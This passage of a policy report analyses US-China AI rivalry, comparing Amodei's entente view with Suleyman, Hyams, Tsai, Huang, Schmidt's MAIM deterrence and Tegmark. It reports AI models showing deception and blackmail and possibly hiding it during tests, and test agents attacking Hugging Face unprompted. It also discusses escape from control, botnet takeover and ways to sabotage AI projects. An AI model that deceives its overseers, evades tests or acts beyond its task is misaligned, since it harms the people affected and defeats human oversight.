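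A hypothetical example shows why this is so demanding. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 99 percent chance of staying under control in a given year. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one escapes control is about 18 percent in the first year and about 87 percent over ten years. A country that won the race would have the best of the 20 systems, but the other 19 would be no safer.

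Suleyman proposes building "humanist superintelligence", systems that would be extremely capable in a particular field, such as medicine or energy, but have limits on their freedom to act alone. His example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85 percent of a medical journal's difficult case challenges, compared with about 20 percent for human doctors. He expects such systems to be easier to contain, but admits that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a "collective action problem" that companies and governments can solve only by coordinating.

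Specialization offers less protection in some fields than in others. A system that diagnoses diseases has no obvious way to build its successor, but one that specializes in writing software might be able to. Suleyman himself has said that a system that can write code can create all kinds of applications and systems.

Microsoft had commercial reasons to launch the team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) linked the launch to Microsoft's renegotiated deal with OpenAI, its main supplier of AI models, and to its intention to catch up in the race to build AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft chose the word "humanist" to contrast itself with rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Suleyman wanted the team to be the best place in the world to build AI, "bar none". A company that starts behind has the most to gain if those ahead slow down, but this doesn't make Suleyman's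 worry about control less reasonable.

He became more specific in September 2026, when Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep people in control of its models. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for AI companies to coordinate, which meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He saw practical obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as finding a neutral party to do the work. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact among the leading laboratories.

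A few days later, Suleyman told CNN that worry about China was no excuse for neglecting safety at home and that regulation would not necessarily slow the United States down, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：不应以中国AI进展为由反对监管* (2026). President Trump had just promised not to hold the industry back in any way. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) points out that in November Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft kept working towards frontier AI and adding AI agents to Windows.

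Over three years, Suleyman's criticism shifted from a contest between two governments, in his piece with Bremmer, to a race among developers, in his 2025 essay. He does not mention China or military power in the later essay. He does not say in either piece whether democracies should hold a decisive advantage if they could get one safely.

### Hyams and concentrated power

Hyams left Indeed in 2025 to campaign for limits on AI. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) called it "a self-serving con" to claim that any US slowdown would hand an existential race to China. He published the piece on 22 September 2026, days before President Trump was due to discuss AI with President Xi Jinping at the White House.

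Hyams's main argument is that many of the loudest supporters of accelerationism stand to benefit from it because they have money in AI. Accelerationism is the belief that people should push technology forward as fast as possible. Hyams traces its influence to a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that preventable deaths caused by holding back AI were "a form of murder". Hyams thinks this argument became unpopular as public concern grew, so its supporters began to talk about China instead. The harms he sees in letting them have their way include lost jobs, loss of control, inequality of wealth and power, and AI tools that help authoritarian governments.

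Hyams also doubts that officials believe their own warnings of a Chinese threat, because their administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China. An investor with a stake in AI could still be right about China, and a government can pursue contradictory policies without being insincere. The argument is a good reason to check what investors and officials say about China, which he goes on to do.

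He writes that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and have made much of their progress by imitating stronger American models through distillation. He thinks Chinese developers would probably slow down if American ones did. China has also regulated AI more tightly than most countries, with rules on deepfakes and on protecting children, and in September of that year its minister of state security argued that AI threatened Communist Party rule.

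A share of computing capacity is not enough to conclude that "China is not close to catching up." Two months earlier, the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. China's fear for its own political system supports his case better, because it gives Beijing a reason to restrain AI even if it doesn't trust Washington.

Hyams wants the two countries to make AI safety a shared priority, citing the nuclear age as a precedent. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, he writes, the United States led a vast international collaboration rather than deregulating nuclear technology and letting private companies race. The United States also built a hydrogen bomb and, by the mid-1960s, about 30,000 warheads. The precedent suggests that rivals can cooperate on safety while they continue to arm.

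Hyams rejects the race and the goal of dominance, but he may not reject chip controls, since he describes chip sales to China as "arming" it. He no longer runs a technology company, so he has no rivals to fall behind. His interest is political, as he sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising group that supports AI regulation.

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that most countries lack both the money and the expertise to compete, and that a race would leave them dependent on a few rich companies and states. Amodei fears concentrated power too, but he hopes to prevent it by placing legal limits on a democratic coalition that is ahead in AI.

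### Tsai and the race without a finish line

"AI is a race among companies, but AI shouldn't be a race between countries," Joe Tsai said in an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He compared access to AI with access to water and air, and asked his audience to imagine one country denying another something essential to life. In his view, the winner is the society with the most people using AI and benefiting from it.

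Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai told a conference in September 2025 that "there's no such thing as winning the race. It's a long marathon", as quoted in Telecom Live's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says*. If countries benefit from AI by using it, one country can succeed without others losing. In one of Tsai's examples, a Chinese hospital uses AI to detect pancreatic cancer early, which leaves American hospitals no worse off.

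Tsai's argument is weakest on military use, the subject that most concerns supporters of the entente view. He acknowledged that some people expect military supremacy to go to whoever develops AI faster. He proposed to "limit that to the military field" and let AI spread everywhere else. Bremmer and Suleyman had explained that this is difficult because a system that drives cars can also drive tanks, and one that diagnoses diseases might be able to design a new disease. A country that shared AI with its rivals for every civilian use would also be giving them much of the military use.

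A person can also believe that the race has no end and still want to be far ahead, as Anthropic does. Cove reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI* that Huang called AI "a long-term, infinite race". No victory in such a race is permanent, but a temporary lead could still last long enough to win a war.

Alibaba stands to gain from the world Tsai describes. It gives away its open Qwen models, which users had downloaded more than 700 million times by early 2026, and rents out computing power to businesses that run AI. It planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, according to Alibaba Group's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI* (2025). In the same account, Tsai says the real contest is between open and closed models, not between nations, and warns against concentrating AI in a few dominant corporations.

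Alibaba would also benefit from freer trade in chips. In 2024 Tsai said China was about two years behind the best language models and blamed American export controls for part of the gap (Digital Commerce 360, 2024). He is also not free to criticize the Chinese government. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba with Tsai and others, largely disappeared from public view after attacking China's financial regulators in 2020. Tsai's remarks are good evidence that a leading Chinese company wants open markets in AI, but little evidence of what Beijing would do with a decisive lead.

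### Huang and the chip trade

Huang objects to restrictions on trade with China. In October 2025, he warned that policies that harm China can also harm America, sometimes more, and urged officials to consider first which policies help America (Ma, 2025). When Kimi K3 alarmed Washington and the stock market the following July, he said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. He also dismissed the idea of "a race with an endpoint", because both countries would be around, and using AI, for a long time. Axios reported both remarks in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

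He does not share Suleyman's fear of moving too fast. In the same interview, he said he wanted Anthropic to offer its restricted cybersecurity model, Mythos, to everyone, and that holding the company back did not benefit the United States.

In a statement to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" and called this imperative for national security and prosperity (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, and the United States to get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. He had a strong reason to sound patriotic, because the senators were questioning him about chip smuggling, but he had also judged the trade restrictions of 2025 by whether they helped America.

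Huang opposes restricting chip sales to China but supports the goal behind the restrictions. He and Anthropic both want other countries to build on American hardware, but they disagree about whether China should be one of them. Chinese developers who cannot buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead and help it improve, but selling them Nvidia chips gives them better chips and models sooner.

Nvidia makes money from those sales, and Huang is open about the connection. He told Axios that free AI models, including Chinese ones, "should be great for chips", since wider use of AI increases demand for hardware. Cutting off China has also proved hard. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the senators he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled there, though he maintained that the company had obeyed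 the law.

### How common is this view among AI companies?

Few heads of leading AI companies openly reject dominance as a goal, though many now support slower or safer progress. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. Amodei still held the entente view, so agreeing with him about pace did not mean rejecting a democratic lead. Martin adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive to keep going.

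Hassabis's standards body also drew praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Suleyman's superior at Microsoft, according to The Information. But a company can submit its models to safety tests and still hope that its country will dominate. Among leaders at the top American developers, Hassabis and Suleyman come closest to rejecting the race, but neither has publicly ruled out a decisive advantage for democracies.

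## Where do they agree and disagree with the entente view on cyber and military power?

Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei both expect a large lead in AI to bring enormous military power. Both also want the United States to build more drones, keep its advantage in chips and eventually agree on rules with China. They disagree about whether China would tolerate an American lead of that size, and about what Washington should do with one. Demis Hassabis has said little about either question.

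| Claim | Schmidt and his co-authors | Hassabis | Entente view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large AI lead could be militarily decisive | Yes, and it might overturn nuclear deterrence | No public position | Yes, and three years might be enough |
| Rivals would tolerate such a lead | No, they would sabotage it | No public position | Rivals would eventually join the coalition or face containment |
| Democracies should deny chips to China | Partly; the controls are mainly meant to stop terrorists | No public position | Yes, together with allies |
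| Armed forces should adopt AI | Yes, with human approval for escalatory attacks | Supports AI for national security in general terms | Yes, so as to outmatch autocracies |
| Democracies should use the lead for bargaining | No, shared vulnerability should bring rivals to the table | Would use access to the US market | Yes |
| The contest should end in shared rules | Yes, with inspections and later a joint project | Yes, with common safety standards | Yes, on terms the coalition sets |

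Hassabis has talked mostly about safety tests and the speed of development. At Davos in January 2026, he said Chinese companies were about six months behind American ones, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. He has not said how far ahead democracies should be or what they should do with a military advantage, so neither camp can claim his support on those points.

### Tolerance and bargaining

Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They don't say how large, so a government that followed their advice would not know how far ahead it could safely get. Most of their argument concerns a bid for strategic monopoly, but this sentence could also cover the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants by 2028.

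Amodei hopes that adversaries will find joining his coalition more attractive than resisting it. His latest plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), called for slower AI development in September 2026. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign datacentres. Beijing's first reaction came within two days, when China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. An angry statement is easy for a government to make, so it is evidence that China resents the chip controls but not that it would risk an attack to end an American lead.

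The two camps also disagree about what would get China to negotiate. Anthropic calls a democratic lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. Schmidt and his co-authors expect states to accept inspections because each can sabotage the other's projects. Both approaches involve pressure, but under the entente view only the authoritarian side has to worry about what happens if talks fail.

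Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). He wants the United States to threaten throttling, through pressure over chips, to encourage a mutual deal on pacing. The threat gives China a reason to agree only if Washington would not carry it out once China agreed. In November, Amodei again supported talks with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On those terms, China would lose access to the chips whether or not it cooperated, so Amodei would have to rely on other inducements.

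### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

Schmidt's paper combines deterrence with a nonproliferation programme, aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states, and a competitiveness programme, aimed mainly at rival powers. He and his co-authors call the combination a "Multipolar Strategy" because it would leave several responsible states with advanced AI.

As the first part of their nonproliferation programme, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and to know where each one is. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with good records might avoid some paperwork if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit datacentres and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm between visits that the chips were still there. Officials would also verify the disposal of old chips, so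 that nobody could declare them broken and then sell them.

The co-authors expect features on the chips themselves to reduce smuggling, though not to end it. A chip can estimate its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. This is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. Updated firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, could disable a chip that crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew its authorization. It could also let a chip connect only to others on an approved list, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips could not easily combine them to train a large model.

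Although they present the programme as a defence against terrorists, it would affect China too. Their example of smuggling is a Singapore company that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China. They also criticize supporters of the hands-off strategy for being willing to sell chips to adversaries. They list export controls again under competitiveness, as a way to guarantee a country's own supply, but seizing a shipment would affect a Chinese company in much the same way under either justification.

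The co-authors' purpose still differs from Amodei's. They hope that if the United States guards its chips like nuclear material, China will do the same with its own. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. A tracked chip in a known Beijing datacentre is reasonably safe from terrorists, but in the entente view it still helps China catch up. Testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

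The programme's other measures apply to AI models and the companies that make them:

- Developers would protect model weights against well-funded terrorists and against employees who wanted to release them for ideological reasons.
- Governments would agree not to allow the publication of weights for any model as skilled as an expert virologist. This would bind American and Chinese developers alike.
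- AI companies would check the identity of customers who wanted access to dangerous biological knowledge, and governments would test whether the companies' safeguards worked.
- Courts could hold a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm, for instance by building a weapon of mass destruction.

Amodei could accept nearly all of these. He also wants mandatory tests for biological and cyber risks, and he shares the co-authors' worry about terrorists. Amodei and the co-authors disagree about how well developers should protect their models from other governments, and this disagreement matters much more in cyber conflict.

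### Arming against rival states

The competitiveness programme would strengthen a country's armed forces and industry against its rivals, above all China. The co-authors warn that inventing a technology is not enough. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it more systematically in the Second.

They think large-scale drone production is almost unavoidable for any state that wants to defend itself in future wars. They want secure supply chains because many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for important drone and robot parts, which Beijing could withhold in a crisis. They also want hotlines and regular exchanges between rivals, since a drone that strayed over a disputed border could start a fight that neither government intended.

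The co-authors also want armed forces to use AI for hacking, which it could do faster and more cheaply than people, and for command and control, where it could sort through reports from land, sea, air and computer networks faster than any staff officer. They fear that officers would end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". They would require a person to approve any attack that was severe or likely to widen the war, but would worry less about human approval of every small engagement. They want to prevent a "flash war", in which automated systems turn a small mistake into destructive reprisals before anyone can step in. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes.

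Amodei proposes an off switch for autonomous weapons, held by judges or a legal panel, to stop a government from turning the weapons on its own people. The switch would help to prevent a coup, and a country could also require an officer's approval to help prevent an accidental war.

The co-authors want governments to subsidize advanced chip factories at home. Nearly all high-end AI chips come from Taiwan, and the co-authors say many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10 percent or more. China invests about as much in its chip industry each year as the United States committed in its entire CHIPS Act. An invasion would therefore hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI, and the co-authors think it could give China a decisive advantage. They also want easier immigration for AI scientists. In one survey, 60 percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the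 United States reported serious immigration difficulties.

This is a programme for staying ahead, and the co-authors say openly that they want the Western world to remain "at the forefront". Its more limited ambition is supposed to separate it from Amodei's programme. The great powers would compete to make more chips and drones but would stop trying to be "the only state with capable AIs".

That limit would be hard to keep, because the number of chips a country has largely determines how good its AI can be. The co-authors themselves report a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests. A country that won the chip contest by a wide margin would probably win the AI contest too, even if it never announced a bid for superintelligence.

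### Cyber superiority

Under MAIM, each great power must remain able to break into the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues say a spy could watch most AI companies with only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. A saboteur could then corrupt the training data, alter the model's weights, interfere with the software that handles faulty chips, or shut down the cooling. Because training is unpredictable even without sabotage, the developer might blame the failure on bad luck.

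The co-authors suggest measuring the deterrent by counting the critical undisclosed flaws that could disable a major AI project. By that measure, fixing such a flaw weakens the deterrent.

They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Each side deliberately stayed vulnerable, because a country with a good enough shield could have launched a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. The comparison is weaker for computer networks, because governments have many reasons to fix software flaws, whereas a missile shield had few uses beyond nuclear defence. No government is likely to promise to leave its software flaws unfixed.

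Amodei wants the opposite of shared vulnerability. He would require advanced AI developers to protect their weights, test their own defences regularly and work with the government against "major threat actors", which would presumably include Chinese state hackers. His coalition would produce AI-led cyberdefences and build classified computing capacity for its members. These measures make sense if the aim is to keep a lead, because a rival that stole the best model would quickly catch up.

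Schmidt and his co-authors think that level of security could take years to achieve. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would also struggle to get security clearances. Removing them would send talent abroad. Moving the remaining staff to an isolated site would look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

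In the entente view, cyber superiority protects democracies and lets them put pressure on autocracies. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had produced a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In the company's better scenario for 2028, as summarized by Blockchain News, the American lead extends to cybersecurity and greatly reduces China's ability to exploit such systems. Amodei would also help democratic intelligence agencies weaken autocracies from within.

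#### How a cyber lead would undo the deterrent

A model that finds flaws can help repair its owner's systems and break into someone else's. Suppose Chinese hackers know 50 flaws they could use to disable an American AI project, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. If an American model finds 45 of these flaws and engineers fix them, the hackers' chance of success with the remaining five is about 23 percent.

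If the same model also finds new ways into Chinese datacentres, the United States can still stop a Chinese project, but China can no longer count on stopping an American one, so only China is still deterred. MAIM therefore depends on the assumption that no country yet has a cyber lead of this kind.

The assumption also affects when a rival would act. If China's leaders expected their 50 flaws to shrink to five within a year, they would have a reason to use them now. Under MAIM, the great powers are supposed to use sabotage only against bids for dominance. But if a rival used an ordinary commercial model to fix a lot of software, a country could lose its means of sabotage, and with it the deterrent, well before any such bid and without anyone crossing a red line.

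At least one Chinese specialist saw Mythos Preview in terms similar to Amodei's comparison of marines and swordsmen. Anthropic quotes a cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. One analyst doesn't speak for Beijing, and China could feel outmatched without deciding to attack.

A cyber lead would not make an American project completely safe. A rival could still bribe or blackmail an employee, or threaten something unrelated to AI. Schmidt and his co-authors say that no one can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one takes three to five times as long to build. Cyber superiority would therefore first remove most of the quiet, deniable methods, leaving the rival to decide whether stopping the project was worth using methods far more likely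 to start a war.

Helping both sides defend themselves would reduce the danger of cyberwar but increase the need for inspections. If the United States shared its discoveries so that China could fix its systems too, neither could exploit the other's power grid or banks as easily, and each would have less to fear from a surprise cyberattack. But each could then pursue superintelligence behind good defences.

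Schmidt and his co-authors have a similar difficulty with their own military programme. They want states to improve their AI hacking. This would preserve the deterrent if the great powers improved at about the same rate, but if one improved much more than the others, its lead would undermine the balance that was supposed to make competition safe.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars*, subtitled "the AGI Entente Delusion", in response to Amodei's 2024 proposal. He objected most to the words "scaling quickly", which he read as a euphemism for racing to build AGI. He thought that if the West adopted this strategy, China would almost certainly follow, and that both would then neglect safety to win.

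Tegmark distinguished an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either one finishes. He considered the race to AGI a suicide race because he expected companies to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling it. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company with a real plan would share it so that rivals could control their AGI too.

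Tegmark proposed that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for particular goals, such as developing medicines or preventing road deaths. Each country would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. Regulators already expect this of jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001 percent per hour. Once the United States and China had both set such standards for their own benefit, they could harmonize them and press other countries to adopt them.

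Building only tool AI would reduce the danger of losing control, but not the danger of domination. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders want weapons they can control. A perfectly obedient hacking system could still shut down a rival's power grid, and obedient drones could defeat its army. If one country got far enough ahead in such tools, its rivals would have the same reason to fear it that Schmidt and his co-authors describe.

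#### Amodei's reply on control

Amodei gave his fullest answer to this kind of pessimism in January 2026, though he did not address it to Tegmark. He thinks people who predict disaster from first principles mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. They often assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal and seek power to achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

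He considers loss of control a real risk with a measurable probability, but rejects the argument from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. Models have shown deception, blackmail and other unwanted behaviour, and some may hide it during tests. In November he added that careful developers can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

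One reader who replied to Tegmark's essay thought Tegmark and Amodei differed mainly over which disaster was more likely. The reader put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervened.

The case for racing depends on the risks one assumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of permanent tyranny from 50 to 10 percent but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 25 percent. If only one of these disasters can happen, the total risk falls from 55 to 35 percent, so racing looks sensible. If it makes loss of control 80 percent likely, as a pessimist like Tegmark might believe, racing looks reckless. Schmidt and his co-authors would add the risk of war with a frightened rival. A 20 percent chance of such a war would bring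 the first total back to 55 percent, cancelling the benefit of racing.

### Would restraint hand the lead to autocracies?

Amodei's most persuasive reply is that democracies cannot make the world safe by holding back on their own. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thought democratic developers could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed, because China would pass them if they slowed further.

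*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese developers would run the risks of losing control of AI that American companies were trying to prevent. The second is that, if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

This is the control dilemma that Schmidt and his co-authors describe, with China in the lead. Amodei uses the argument to explain why America must stay ahead of China, but a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify stopping America. Amodei would answer that democracies are less likely to abuse their power, but even if he is right, the official has no reason to risk his country's safety on it.

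The argument against unilateral restraint is sound, but few of the critics recommend such restraint. Hassabis has said that a pause by the West alone would be useless, and Schmidt wants to build datacentres faster. The argument does count against Tegmark, who expects each country to restrict AGI out of self-interest. If the United States restricted AGI and China's leaders judged their interests differently, China would gain the lead that Amodei fears.

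Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, questions whether that lead would be so dangerous to other countries. A government can be autocratic at home without being aggressive abroad, and Amodei himself says that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic offers some evidence about China's conduct abroad. It says in its policy paper that the Chinese government uses AI to hack foreign companies and agencies, that its armed forces use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that its exports of surveillance technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent. The United States also hacks foreign governments and buys military AI, so this evidence shows that China is a serious rival but does not prove that it would use a lead for conquest.

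*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China like a religion and ignoring contrary evidence. Amodei can sound very certain when he writes that democracies need to lead. He is more careful elsewhere, and in January he warned that his concerns might turn out to be moot and that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined.

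### Bauschard's questions about the lead

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts much of Amodei's case. He thinks the United States needs competitive drones and cyberdefences and would be reckless to abandon AI while China continued. But he objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a Chinese lead in AI would result in Chinese military domination, a gap that debaters call "an incomplete link chain".

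A country might lead in one kind of AI and trail in another. In Bauschard's example, an American model solves the hardest mathematics problem while Chinese systems run in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He would ask whether any claimed advantage works outside a test, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it can defeat countermeasures and will outlast the next model release. A few extra points on a benchmark might change nothing, but a country whose hackers could enter American weapons systems undetected would have a serious advantage.

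Anthropic has a partial answer. In its paper, it treats having the best models as the most important of four areas of competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability, but accepts that better models alone are not enough. Anthropic also says a regime could field new AI abilities in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for software, since an army can load a better targeting program onto drones it already owns.

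The idea that a country could dominate through better AI models is much less plausible for the drones themselves. Bauschard points out that an army needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and a way to move equipment to the front. Schmidt and his co-authors make a similar point with their story about tanks, and they note that many countries rely on China for drone parts. Even with the better model, the United States could have a worse supply of motors and batteries than China.

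#### A closing window

Bauschard's other main objection is close to Schmidt's. Amodei thinks an American lead gives developers time to be careful. Bauschard writes that China could see that lead as "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

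The chip policy could backfire most badly over Taiwan. A Chinese invasion would cut off most of the West's supply of new AI chips. It would cut off China's supply too if China can buy them, so the more completely the coalition denies China these chips, the less China loses if the factories stop working. Chinese leaders would have many other reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan, so chip controls alone are unlikely to decide the matter. But the entente strategy would weaken one of those reasons while the coalition still depended on the island.

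Amodei does not answer this objection directly in his autumn essays, though he supports some measures that could reduce the danger. He wants democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments where they can verify compliance, and in November he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Schmidt and his co-authors want hotlines too. A hotline could help two governments recognize an accident, but it would not make China less afraid of a deliberate American advantage.

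#### Whose side would the AI be on?

Bauschard sees a contradiction in how Amodei describes AI. Amodei says in his writing on safety that AI might escape human control and remake society, but when he writes about China, he treats the same systems as obedient tools of ordinary governments. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

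In January, Amodei considered separately what would happen if a "country of geniuses" had hostile aims of its own and what would happen if it followed a dictator's orders. Separating the cases makes each clearer, but a government deciding how fast to build has to face both at once, because a military lead is useful only if the AI that provides it obeys.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The same abilities would give a country cyber superiority.

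He called for a slowdown partly because of the incident and partly because of AI's growing role in building its own successors, which he now thinks developers should pursue "very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His position is now close to that of Schmidt and his co-authors on the step they consider most dangerous, and further from the "scaling quickly" that Tegmark attacked in 2024. But he still wants to keep the American lead, so his proposals address China's fear of an accident more than its fear of defeat.

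## Could any country gain and keep a decisive AI lead?

Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei both assume that one country could get far enough ahead in AI to overpower the others. By most estimates, the best American models were only months ahead of the best Chinese ones at the end of 2026. Such a lead might still become decisive if AI sped up research in the leading country alone and that country could turn better models into weapons before its rivals caught up.

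### How large the gaps are now

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people use through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

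The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable.

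The gap also seems to be wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only security skills. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between two closed OpenAI models, one from March (157) and one from April (162). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

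Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On one set of 70 tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed Anthropic model from February, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The two institutions used different tests and their ranges overlap, so their results don't show whether the gap grew between July and October.

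It is hard to tell from a gap in months how much better the leading model is. *The state of open source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) uses data on the longest tasks that models can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. The best closed models doubled that length every 5.5 months and led open ones by about 4.4 months, so they could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. On the same trend, the three-year lead that Amodei has suggested could be decisive would make the leader's tasks about 93 times as long, which is the difference between a 12-hour task and one of about eight minutes.

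Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trends like these have rarely held steady for long, but this one does not suggest that a three-year lead is coming.

### A gap between models is not a gap between countries

By Raschka's method, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leader, while China's Kimi was 93 days behind. Ergo trails Kimi by about three months because the strongest American developers keep their best models closed, so the gap does not show that the United States is behind China.

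Both countries also have models the public cannot use. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, charted the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his charts include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers also seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Comparing only released models could therefore understate or overstate the American lead.

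Estimates of the gap between countries come mainly from people in the industry. In January, Hassabis put it at about six months, and in May, Anthropic put it at "at least several months". In October, Schmidt, who once thought the United States was one to two years ahead, said six months. None describes a lead of years, though they have different interests in the answer and any of them could be wrong by several months.

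These figures also don't measure what a government can do with the models its companies build. Its armed forces may need months to connect a new model to their systems, and its spies may have tools that never appear in any ranking.

### What a six-month lead could become

Amodei fears that recursive self-improvement would turn a short lead into a very long one, though the length of the lead would depend on whether the follower also speeds up.

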